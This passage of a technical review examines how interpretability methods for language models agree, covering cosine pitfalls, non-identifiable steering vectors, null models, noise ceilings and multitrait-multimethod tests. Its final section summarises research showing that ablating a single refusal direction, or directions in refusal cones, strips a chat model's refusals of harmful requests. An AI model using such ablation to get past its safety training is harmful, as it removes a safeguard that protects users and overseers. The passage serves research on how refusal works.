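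The cosine between a probe and a steering vector depends on the coordinates used for the activations. A steering vector v is a displacement, so a change of coordinates A turns it into Av. A probe's weights w must become A⁻ᵀw to give the same readings in the new coordinates. Suppose v and w are both (1, 1), so their cosine is 1. Stretching the second axis threefold turns v into (1, 3) and w into (1, 1/3), and their cosine falls to 0.6. Their dot product w·v is 2 both before and after. The dot product is how much the probe's reading rises when a researcher adds v to the activations, so it is often better to report than the cosine.

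How much the choice of coordinates matters also depends on the part of the model being studied. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* points out that attention heads compare query and key vectors only through their dot products. In ordinary attention, one can transform the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose without changing the model's output. The cosine between two keys therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of weights. This transformation does not change the residual stream, so it does not affect cosines measured there. Principal angles have the same weakness as cosines, because rotations and uniform rescaling preserve both but general changes of coordinates do not. Changing coordinates does not affect whether two subspaces coincide or how many dimensions they share.

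### Can behaviour identify a steering vector?

Two vectors may have a low cosine in any reasonable coordinates and still do the same job. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* argues that this is the normal situation. For small steering strengths α, adding αv to an activation changes the model's logits (its raw scores for each possible next token) by about αJv. Here J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. The null space of J contains every vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0, and for any such vector

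J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

To this approximation, steering with v + v₀ has the same effect as steering with v. If the activation has d dimensions and J has rank r, the null space of J has d − r dimensions. If r is less than d, infinitely many steering vectors fit the behavioural evidence equally well.

The algebra is correct for one prompt, but J changes from prompt to prompt. A vector is invisible on all prompts only if it lies in every prompt's null space. Suppose a model reads the first two of three coordinates on one prompt and the last two on another. Each null space is a line, but the lines meet only at zero, so the two prompts together identify the vector. The paper asserts that all prompts share a large null space because they probe the same outputs, but it does not measure this overlap.

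The paper estimates the size of the null space from a different quantity, the number of dimensions in which activations varied appreciably across 200 prompts. It found about 60 such dimensions out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, and 116–139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. It treats the remaining dimensions as having no effect on the output, but a model may respond strongly to a change in a direction that rarely varies on ordinary prompts. Also, if the calculation used one activation per prompt, the activations could span at most 200 dimensions, so at least 95% of Llama's dimensions would have been counted as inert regardless of their effect on later layers. The paper acknowledges that it did not check whether the two kinds of null space coincide.

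The experiments tested five traits in both models: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, the steering vector v was the mean difference between activations on 50 pairs of prompts, and existing classifiers scored the steered outputs. Adding a random vector perpendicular to v changed the scores very little. Over ten random vectors per trait, the average Cohen's d was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

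However, these random vectors had length one, and the paper does not give the length of v. If v had length 10, adding one of them would turn it by less than 6 degrees, and few people would expect the output to change. Even so, the agreement varied. In a larger test with 50 random vectors, the average exceeded the paper's own threshold of 0.2 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama. In a test across different kinds of prompts, it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which the paper attributes to noisy classifiers.

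An appendix compares perturbations as long as v. Adding one to v moved the logits 54–84% as far as steering had in Llama and 85–105% as far in Qwen, whereas a vector in the null space would not have moved them at all. The paper compares such a perturbation to turbulence, which carries energy but does not push the trait in a consistent direction. This may well be right, but then v and the perturbed vector affect the output differently and agree only on one score.

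Adding the perturbation moved the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v with a random vector of the same length, which the paper takes as supporting evidence. But replacing v both removes its effect and adds the effect of the random vector. If these effects have sizes a and b and are roughly perpendicular, the total change is about √(a² + b²), which is larger than b. For formality in Llama, a is 119 and b is about 64, so the predicted change is 135. The measured change was 137. The ratio would therefore be below 1 in almost any model, whether or not it has a null space.

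The most relevant result for agreement between methods comes from comparing mean-difference vectors with PCA vectors. Across the ten combinations of model and trait, the cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 (for sentiment in Llama) to +0.32, but their effects on the scores always differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. The paper concludes that geometrically different vectors can have equivalent effects.

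This conclusion depends on how well the steering worked. If neither vector changes a score, the two are trivially equivalent to each other and to no steering. The paper plots scores against steering strength and reports that steering reliably shifted behaviour, but it gives no numerical trait scores for the unsteered models. The effects may also have been weak. PCA does not determine a vector's sign, so about half of the ten PCA vectors should have pushed the trait the wrong way, unless someone chose the signs. With strong steering, those vectors would have had very different effects from the mean differences, but none did. The algebra shows that different directions can produce the same behaviour, but these experiments do not show how much ambiguity there is in practice.

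### Steering for faithful reasoning

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, July 2026) provides the missing comparison with unsteered behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark attributed to a Stanford professor. Models often follow such cues without mentioning them in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. The steering was meant to make the models acknowledge the cue.

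They built steering vectors in four ways. Two were differences in means, one from the model's own reasoning and one from templates. The other two came from gradient descent, which adjusted a vector until the model was likely to produce a target text. One target text mentioned the specific cue, and the other was a general resolution to consider any hints in the problem. They scaled all the vectors to the same length before steering.

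Steering worked reliably only in the largest of three models, Gemma-3 12B, and mainly on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. For that model on MMLU, all four methods raised the share of answers that acknowledged the cue by 24 to 28 percentage points. Steering with the difference in means from the model's own reasoning added an acknowledgement to 29% of the answers and removed one from only 3%. We would expect more removals if steering had merely disturbed the model. The share of cue-following answers that hid the cue fell from 31% to 5%.

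Nguyen and colleagues compared the directions on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In all three models, the optimised vectors were almost perpendicular to the differences in means, with cosines no larger than 0.04 in absolute value. The two differences in means had a cosine of 0.80 with each other in Gemma-3 12B, but only 0.26 in Gemma-3 4B and −0.01 in Qwen-3.5 9B.

The clear effects and the cosines come from different benchmarks. On GPQA, with the same cue, the difference in means raised acknowledgement in Gemma-3 12B by only 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of 9. The near-perpendicular vectors therefore had similar effects partly because none of them clearly did much. Nguyen and colleagues do not report cosines between the methods on MMLU, where the effects were large. The optimised vectors were probably close to perpendicular to the differences in means there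 too, since they were in every model on GPQA, but the steering layer on MMLU was different.

The study also found the opposite mismatch, where two datasets produce similar directions that lack the intended effect. In Qwen-3.5 9B, the vectors from GPQA and from BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, came from the same layer and had a cosine of 0.46, far above chance, yet steering had little effect.

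### Hundreds of perpendicular vectors with one effect

In 2024, researchers found a more extreme mismatch between direction and behaviour in a small chat model called Qwen1.5-1.8B. They started with a vector of length 7 that made the model write code when added at layer 8. They then used gradient descent to find new vectors one at a time, each producing similar activations at layer 16 but perpendicular to the original and to every vector already found. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, they found about 800 vectors that made the model write code, mostly in Python.

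A single feature for code, rather than hundreds, could explain why all these vectors work. Suppose later layers respond to one direction r. The squared cosines of mutually perpendicular vectors with r add up to at most 1, so 800 of them can each have a cosine of 1/√800, or about 0.035. The new vectors were about 20 long, so each could push the activation about 0.7 along r. The original vector, with length 7, would produce the same push if its cosine with r were 0.1. This would also explain why the new vectors stopped working when the experimenter shortened them to length 7.

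The explanation is incomplete, though. Averaging several vectors preserves their average push along r, so the average of the first 20 should still have produced code, but it did so only after the experimenter scaled it up. The response must therefore depend on more than the push along one fixed direction. Vectors this long may also take the activations outside their normal range.

A follow-up traced the effects through the model on a different prompt. At layer 16, different coding vectors produced very similar activations, while random vectors produced dissimilar ones. The search had aimed for similar activations at that layer, but only on the original prompt. A researcher who looked only at layer 8 would have counted hundreds of unrelated directions, even though their effects were similar by layer 16. Cheng and colleagues found something similar with refusal, where vectors with cosine similarities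 of only 0.10–0.42 worked through largely interchangeable circuits.

A low cosine similarity between two methods' vectors is poor evidence that the methods have found different mechanisms. Matching effects on behaviour are equally poor evidence that they have found the same one, because strengthening praise and suppressing disgust can change a model's verdict in the same way. To tell whether the mechanisms are the same, researchers have to follow both vectors' effects through the later layers, by comparing the activations there or by testing whether the circuit that carries one vector's effect can also carry the other's.

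## Testing agreement against chance and search

Two methods can return similar results even when there is no feature to find. The amount of similarity depends on the measure, the model, and how many comparisons the researchers tried before reporting one. A cosine of 0.3 or an overlap of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing what values to expect if the feature were absent.

### How much agreement chance produces

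Suppose u and v are random unit vectors in d dimensions. If we rotate the space so that u lies along the first axis, their cosine is v's first coordinate. The squares of v's coordinates add up to 1 and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) calculates a standard deviation of 0.051 for 384 dimensions, or about 3 degrees either side of a right angle. In 4,096 dimensions it is 0.016, so a cosine of 0.3 is 19 standard deviations from zero.

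This calculation assumes that every direction is equally likely. If the directions a method returns tend to fall in a small part of the space, chance produces much higher cosines. *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* (2026), a quantum-computing paper, handles this case by replacing d with an effective dimension. For random directions with covariance Σ, it is

d_eff = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

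which is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along the separate axes. If all the variance lies evenly in 25 of the 4,096 dimensions, the effective dimension is 25 and the standard deviation is 0.2. The same cosine of 0.3 is then only 1.5 standard deviations from zero. A single direction that holds a fifth of the variance also brings the effective dimension down to about 25, however evenly the rest is spread, though the formula is rougher in that case and the true standard deviation is about 0.16.

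Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, which studies models that generate both text and images. In the middle layers of one model, two random activations from the same medium had a cosine of about 0.75, and a text activation and an image activation had one of 0.65. Steering vectors are differences between average activations, so most of what the activations share cancels. The happy–sad vectors from text and images had a cosine of 0.47, which they compared with a random-direction baseline of ±0.03. That baseline is too narrow if the differences also lie mostly along a few directions. The results for size, distance and left–right position are better evidence, because the same procedure gave cosines near zero and so does not produce high ones automatically.

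Two sets of components can overlap a lot by chance. If two methods each pick k of N attention heads at random, they share about k²/N heads, and the two sets together contain about 2k − k²/N. Dividing the first number by the second gives a Jaccard overlap of k/(2N − k).

| Comparison | Chance level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of two directions | Standard deviation 1/√d | 0.016 for d = 4,096 |
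| Cosine, concentrated variance | Standard deviation about 1/√d_eff | 0.2 for d_eff = 25 |
| Jaccard overlap of two sets of k out of N | About k/(2N − k) | 0.35 for 300 of 576 heads |
| Average squared cosine of the principal angles between two k-dimensional subspaces | k/d | 0.06 for k = 256, d = 4,096 |

Small circuits overlap much less by chance. Two random sets of 9 heads from the 144 in GPT-2 small have an overlap of about 0.03. But if both methods select heads only from the last three layers, which have 36 heads, the chance overlap rises to 0.14.

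When researchers compare subspaces, the result depends on which measure they report. For two random 256-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, the average squared cosine of the principal angles is 0.06, but the cosine of the smallest principal angle is about 0.48.

### Building a null model

These formulas cover only the simplest kind of chance. A null model also accounts for the data, the network and the steps of the analysis. To build one, researchers:

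1. choose a measure of agreement and compute it for the real case;
2. make a version of the data or the model without the claimed structure, changing as little else as possible;
3. repeat the whole analysis on this version, including any choice of layer or threshold;
4. do this B times and compute a p-value.

The p-value is

p = (1 + number of null results at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

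It can never be lower than 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 repetitions and 0.0099 for 100.

Shuffling the labels of a contrast set is the test that takes the least compute. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues used 1,000 shuffles in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) to test probes that detect whether a model's own answer is right. They chose each probe's layer using validation data and kept that layer for every test. On one model and dataset, neither logistic regression nor difference in means convincingly beat the shuffles.

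A researcher can test agreement rather than accuracy by giving both methods the same shuffled labels and comparing the directions they return. Suppose the directions from a probe and a difference in means have a cosine similarity of 0.9 when computed from the real labels and 0.85 when computed from shuffled ones. Nearly all of the agreement would then come from the methods' formulas and shared examples. Shuffling the labels separately for each method would hide this.

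Steering vectors need a different comparison, usually with random directions. Luo, Liang and Xuan (*SteerCheck*, 2026) showed how much the choice of random directions matters. They took a mean-difference vector meant to reduce sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Qwen3-14B, and compared its effect on 128 test items with those of three families of 320 random directions. They scaled every direction to change the model's predictions on neutral prompts by the same amount. The mean-difference vector raised the behaviour score by 4.23.

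| Random directions | Standard deviation of cosine with the real vector | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 | 95th percentile of effect | Draws that beat the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the space | 0.014 | 0% | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Within the top eight principal components | 0.34 | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Pair differences averaged with random signs | 0.58 | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

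The real vector clearly beat the first two families on average effect. Against the third, its corrected p-value was 0.016, above the 0.01 threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. A direction from a second method with a cosine of 0.5 to the real vector would have been 35 standard deviations above chance by the first comparison, 1.5 by the second and less than 1 by the third.

The third comparison is a poor test for cosines, although it looks the fairest because it uses the real pairs and scrambles only which member of each pair counts as positive. If every pair differed by the same vector, as in a perfect contrast set, averaging the differences with random signs would give a short multiple of that vector, and rescaling it to length one would restore the original direction or its opposite. The null directions would then contain the feature they were meant to lack. Luo and colleagues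 found that collecting more pairs does not help much, because the real part and the rest of the average shrink at the same rate. All four random draws that beat the real vector had cosines with it of at least 0.80. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines between the null directions and the real one, which requires no further runs of the model.

Luo and colleagues also found that quite different directions can have fairly similar effects on behaviour. Directions from anywhere in the space averaged 26.5% of the real vector's effect, and directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to that vector had 73%. They made this comparison after seeing the results, for one behaviour at one layer of one model, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

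Researchers can compare a circuit with random circuits of the same size. A fair comparison also matches the number of components in each layer, because many methods favour late layers. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) uses random connections to test whether a circuit contains anything unnecessary. It adds random connections to the circuit, removes one of them, and measures how much the circuit's score changes. Removing a connection from the original circuit should change the score more than removing an added one. The paper corrects for the number of tests, since a circuit may have hundreds of connections.

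### Randomised networks and dead salmons

A more demanding comparison applies the same analysis to an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* feeds 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT model with random weights, averages the activations over each sentence, and checks whether the principal components of each layer correlate with sentiment. Some do, with p-values below 0.05, and a probe also predicts sentiment better than guessing. With enough tests, some will succeed by luck, which explains both these correlations and the salmon's apparent emotions. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations.

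The paper's next experiment is more worrying because no such correction helps. It trained sentiment probes on 1,000 sentences, using the real BERT and 100 versions with random weights. The real model's probe did much better than chance at every layer, but it was not statistically distinguishable from the probes on random networks at any layer. For parts of speech, only the real model's middle layers were distinguishable from the random networks.

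A random network still gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn that "wonderful" is positive and "dreadful" is negative without relying on the network's training. Difference in means can use the same words, so it may well agree with the probe in a random network too. To credit the agreement to something the model has learned, researchers should show that the two methods agree less in random networks. If they agree just as much there, that would not mean the trained model lacks the information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that much of the information about parts of speech is already in the token embeddings, and the comparison measures what later layers add.

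Researchers can also randomise only part of a network. The paper did this for probes that predict the location of a named place from Pythia-160m's activations, keeping the trained embeddings and randomising everything after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. Probes on the trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above those on the random versions, so the model had learned something about geography beyond its embeddings. Other options include randomising a single block of layers, rotating the activations at random, and using a checkpoint from early in training.

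The paper distinguishes four ways in which interpretability results go wrong:

- Estimation error: the result varies with the data, the random seed or the settings, or nobody corrected for the number of tests.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when someone looks for a single direction for a concept that lies on a circle.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
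- Mismatch between measurement and claim: for example, researchers measure whether a classifier can read a concept and report that the model uses it.

Standard statistics can deal with estimation error, and null models can expose much of the mismatch, but non-identifiability is harder to deal with. In the paper's smallest example, a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A or only B reproduces the network's behaviour. Suppose two circuit-discovery programs both try deleting A first. Each finds that nothing changes, discards A and returns B. They agree perfectly, and no comparison with random networks would reveal that A would have done just as well. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 would reveal this, because the output changes to 1, which a circuit without A cannot predict.

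### Taking the best of many comparisons

Researchers rarely know in advance which layer or feature to compare, so they often try many and report the best match, which raises the agreement expected by chance. Suppose someone compares a probe's direction with every feature in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 65,536 features. If the features point in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the best match has a cosine of about 0.07. If the features and the probe's direction all lie in the same 25-dimensional subspace but are otherwise random, that cosine rises to about 0.7.

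Research on agreement between different models has dealt with this problem most thoroughly. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks scale up, even between language and vision models, because they converge on a shared statistical model of reality. To test it, researchers give a vision model a set of images, give a language model the matching captions, and compare the activations. Gröger, Wen and Brbić found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that larger models would seem more alike even if they had nothing in common.

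Chance agreement can rise with the width of the models. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure, compares how similar each pair of inputs is in one model with how similar it is in another. For pure noise with n inputs and d dimensions in each model, linear CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs and 8,192 dimensions that is 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Real activations vary in fewer dimensions than noise does, so their baseline is lower, but it still rises with width. Width affects measures based on neighbours much less. Mutual k-nearest neighbours finds each input's k closest inputs in each model and calculates the share that appear in both lists. By chance this is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs, whatever the width.

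Depth can also raise the reported score by chance, because studies usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs of layers. If the pairs' scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about 3.2 standard deviations above average by luck alone. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which makes the effect smaller, but comparing deeper models still gives more chances of a high score.

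Gröger and colleagues correct for both at once. They shuffle the captions so that each image has the wrong one, and use the same shuffle for every layer. They then compute the score for every pair of layers, keep the highest, and repeat this many times. The top 5% of these maxima set a threshold τ. If the real maximum T is above it, the corrected score is

(T − τ) / (1 − τ)

and otherwise it is zero. For example, a maximum of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20. The shuffled analysis has to include the step of taking the maximum. In simulations with pure noise, correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the best still gave scores that rose with depth.

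Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before correction, linear CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' capability ranking, which looked like strong support for the hypothesis. After correction, that correlation fell to 0.45, while the neighbour measure's correlation stayed near 0.85. The team therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the overall geometry.

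In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues argued in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison had changed two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The researchers built a global measure that also ignores exact distances. For each model, they found the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and then counted the links that each pair of models shared. With the same correction, all 204 pairs agreed more than expected by chance on both measures, and both kinds of agreement generally rose with model size. When they also required the distances to match, agreement fell at both scales and the trend with size gradually flattened. They conclude that models converge on relations between inputs, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

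The evidence about distances is convincing, but the evidence for global convergence is weaker than it looks. Across model pairs, the tree measure and the neighbour measure had a rank correlation of 0.97. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links. Some of the correlation therefore comes from how the two measures are defined, just as a probe and a difference in means have to agree.

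### The ceiling set by noise

Agreement between two methods can be compared with the level expected by chance and with the highest level that noise allows. Even when both methods estimate the same direction, their errors differ, so the cosine between their estimates will be below 1.

Suppose a method returns the direction v, of length one, plus a random error e. In a space with many dimensions, errors from separate samples are almost perpendicular to v and to each other. Two estimates by the same method then have a cosine of

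r = 1 / (1 + ‖e‖²)

which is the method's self-agreement. Each estimate has a cosine of √r with v itself. If two methods have self-agreements r₁ and r₂, and the directions they aim at have a cosine of c, then

observed cosine ≈ c × √(r₁r₂)

If two methods have self-agreements of 0.8 and 0.7, their agreement with each other can be at most about 0.75, the square root of the product, even if they have the same target. An observed cosine of 0.6 would then mean that their targets have a cosine of about 0.6/0.75 = 0.8. Charles Spearman introduced this correction for correlations in 1904.

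The correction only works if the two methods make independent errors. If they use the same examples, an unusual example pushes both estimates the same way, so the methods can agree with each other more than either agrees with itself. For example, two methods with the same formula and a self-agreement of 0.4 have a cosine of 1 on the same data, so the correction would put the cosine between their targets at 2.5, which is impossible. Researchers can avoid this by splitting the examples in half, giving one half to each method, and measuring each method's self-agreement between the same halves.

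In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) measured self-agreement on an unusually large set of 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception. They had language models write matching stories for each pair, then computed a difference-in-means direction from them. They also used AUROC to measure how well each direction separated new stories. AUROC is the probability that a random story about the concept scores higher than a random story about its opposite.

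| Stories for each side | AUROC (median, by model) | Cosine between two separate estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 500 (two halves of the full set) | Not given | 0.994–0.995 |

A direction found from eight stories was already a good classifier but was still far from stable. Two methods that each used a different set of eight stories could produce directions with a cosine of 0.4 even if both were estimating the same underlying direction. High accuracy therefore does not mean that a probe has found a direction stable enough to compare with others.

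The noise model above fits these figures well. If averaging m times as many stories divides the squared error by m, a self-agreement of r becomes mr/(1 + (m − 1)r). With 16 times as many stories, 0.39–0.47 becomes 0.91–0.93, exactly as observed. For 500 stories, the formula predicts about 0.98. The observed value is slightly higher, perhaps because the two halves covered the same mix of languages and genres.

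A direction can have high self-agreement and still be wrong. Two language models wrote all the stories, so the directions could reflect a stereotype of honesty that both models share. Scherbakov and colleagues showed that directions from one model's stories classified the other's almost perfectly, which rules out quirks of a single model. They also found matching examples in real conversations and web pages for every concept, though another language model judged the matches.

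Self-agreement also helps interpret disagreement. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) trained steering vectors on seven types of prompt for the same behaviours and found that they pointed in distinct directions but worked about equally well. The prompts account for this difference in direction if vectors from one type of prompt agree with each other much better than with those from another type; otherwise, the difference may only be noise. Braun also found that steering is more reliable when the differences within training pairs point in similar directions, which is also when we would expect high self-agreement.

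### Comparing different concepts

Two methods may agree far more than expected by chance, and as closely as noise allows, because both measure something other than the concept in question. To detect this, researchers need to apply the same methods to other concepts.

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a procedure for testing agreement between methods. Researchers measure several traits with each of several methods and tabulate all the correlations. Different measures of the same trait should agree, which is called convergent validity. They should also agree more than measures of different traits do, which is called discriminant validity. If shyness and anxiety correlate strongly in questionnaires but not in observers' ratings, the questionnaires may be measuring how people like to describe themselves.

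The table below is an invented example for three concepts and three methods: difference in means (DM), distributed alignment search (DAS) and the best-matching SAE feature. The entries are cosines, and those on the diagonal are self-agreements.

| | Sentiment, DM | Formality, DM | Politeness, DM | Sentiment, DAS | Formality, DAS | Politeness, DAS | Sentiment, SAE | Formality, SAE | Politeness, SAE |
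|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, DM | 0.97 | | | | | | | | |
| Formality, DM | 0.30 | 0.95 | | | | | | | |
| Politeness, DM | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.94 | | | | | | |
| Sentiment, DAS | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.72 | | | | | |
| Formality, DAS | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.70 | | | | |
| Politeness, DAS | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.66 | | | |
| Sentiment, SAE | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | | |
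| Formality, SAE | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.75 | |
| Politeness, SAE | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

The three sentiment directions are closer to one another, with cosines of 0.57 to 0.62, than to the directions for any other concept, where no cosine exceeds 0.30. DM and DAS agree more closely than their raw cosine suggests, because noise limits that cosine to 0.84, given the methods' self-agreements of 0.97 and 0.72.

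The evidence for a separate formality feature is weak, although the cosines of 0.45 to 0.55 between methods would be far above chance in a typical model. The DM direction for formality is closer to the DM direction for politeness (0.76) than to the DAS direction for formality (0.55). Formality and politeness directions from different methods have cosines of 0.34 to 0.44, almost as high as those between formality directions. The methods may have found one feature that covers both concepts. A researcher who had studied only formality would have seen three methods agree and reported a formality feature. The next step would be a contrast set with rude formal sentences and polite casual ones.

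The table also shows a method effect. DM's sentiment direction has a cosine of 0.30 with its directions for both other concepts, while the other two methods give at most 0.10. Something about DM, or about the contrast sets as DM uses them, adds a shared component to all its directions. A few very large activations could cause this.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's idea to the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. It tested whether benchmarks for the same concept rank models in similar ways. For capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, benchmarks for different concepts often agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same concept. Benchmarks with the same format sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept. One test of social bias ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias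 benchmarks.

Desai and colleagues could not fill in a complete matrix because the benchmarks were not designed to cover every combination of concept and format. Interpretability researchers can usually run every method on every concept, and the extra contrast sets are cheap. Scherbakov and colleagues spent about $0.48 on the stories for each pair of opposites. The choice of concepts matters more than their number. Telling sentiment from the days of the week is easy, so the comparison should include the concepts most likely to be confused with the one under study. Some concepts really are related, so a high cosine between them need not indicate a fault in the method.

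### What to report

A reader can judge a claim of agreement only if the paper gives enough detail to work out the alternatives. It should include:

- the structure that the methods are supposed to share, the measure of sameness, and the layer and token positions;
- everything the methods have in common, such as examples, labels, judges and formulas;
- how many layers, features, thresholds and prompts the researchers tried, and how they chose the ones they report;
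- the full distribution of agreement under at least one null model that repeats every step of the analysis, and a reason for choosing that null model;
- each method's self-agreement on separate data, and the ceiling that follows from it;
- agreement between different concepts, including the most similar ones;
- comparisons in which the methods disagreed.

Most of these tests take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several null models take no more compute than a single run of the network, and that 20 repetitions are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05. Stricter thresholds need more repetitions. Luo and colleagues first planned to use 100 random directions in each family, but found that no result could have met their threshold of 0.01, because the lowest possible p-value after correcting for three comparisons was 0.03.

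The number of comparisons is the hardest thing for readers to check, since they cannot see unreported analyses. Preregistration addresses this by having researchers publish or lock their hypotheses, measures, null models and thresholds before they see the results. Luo and colleagues did so and recorded every failed or abandoned run. They also tested a concept that should have been easy, switching the model's output from English to French, and it passed in both models they tried. Without such a check, a negative result might only mean that the test was too strict for anything to pass.

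Researchers who preregister a study can still explore their data. Luo and colleagues made their most useful finding, that their strictest null directions resembled the real vector, in an analysis they had not planned. They labelled the analysis as unplanned and left the original verdict unchanged.

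## Refusal: the most studied case

Chat models are trained to decline some requests, usually with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". Refusal is convenient to study because it is easy to recognise and there are ready-made lists of requests that should and should not trigger it. Researchers have applied most of the standard interpretability methods to it, but they disagree about whether these methods have found one feature, several features, or a route to the output that several features share.

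### The single-direction claim

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) argued in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that refusal depends on one direction in each of the 13 open chat models they studied, which had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Most later work tests this claim. They compared 128 harmful instructions from existing safety benchmarks with 128 harmless ones, and used another 32 of each for validation. They computed the difference in mean activations between the two sets at every layer, for each template token that follows the user's instruction. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens would give 160 candidate directions. They kept the one that worked best on the validation examples, both when added and when ablated, provided that it changed little else.

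Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. One model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Ablating the direction greatly reduced refusals of harmful instructions but hardly changed scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Arditi and colleagues also found that adversarial prompts lowered activation along the direction in one model.

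The researchers used steering and ablation to choose the difference-in-means direction, so the agreement between these three methods is not independent. Testing on new instructions rules out a choice that happened to suit the validation examples, but it does not make the methods independent. A matching weight edit does not add a fourth method, since it is equivalent to ablation. The experiments show that each model has a direction with these effects, which the researchers call an "existence proof", but other directions might work just as well.

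### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that other directions do work. They used gradient descent to search for directions with two properties. Adding more of the direction should make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it should reduce refusals of harmful requests without changing the answers to harmless ones. They then looked for whole sets of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone with n dimensions contains every direction of the form

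λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

where the b's are perpendicular vectors of length one. The coefficients cannot be negative because subtracting a refusal direction works against refusal. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, although the weakest directions in a cone had less effect as its dimension grew.

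A single feature could produce the whole five-dimensional cone under steering. As with the hundreds of perpendicular vectors that made a model write code, each direction in the cone may work because it partly points along one direction r that later layers respond to. If r points along the sum of the five b's, every direction in the cone has a cosine of at least 1/√5, or about 0.45, with r. This explanation fits the ablation results less well, because if an activation lies along r, removing its component along one b reduces its component along r by only a fifth. The ablation results are therefore better evidence than the steering results that refusal involves more than one direction.

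Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether perpendicular directions act independently. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, and ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers. This can happen, for example, if a layer adds the first coordinate of an activation to the second, which turns (1, 1) into (1, 2). Ablating the first coordinate beforehand gives (0, 1) instead, so the second coordinate is half as large even though the two axes are perpendicular.

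This led them to a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every layer l in the set,

cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, λ) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾ after ablating μ, λ)

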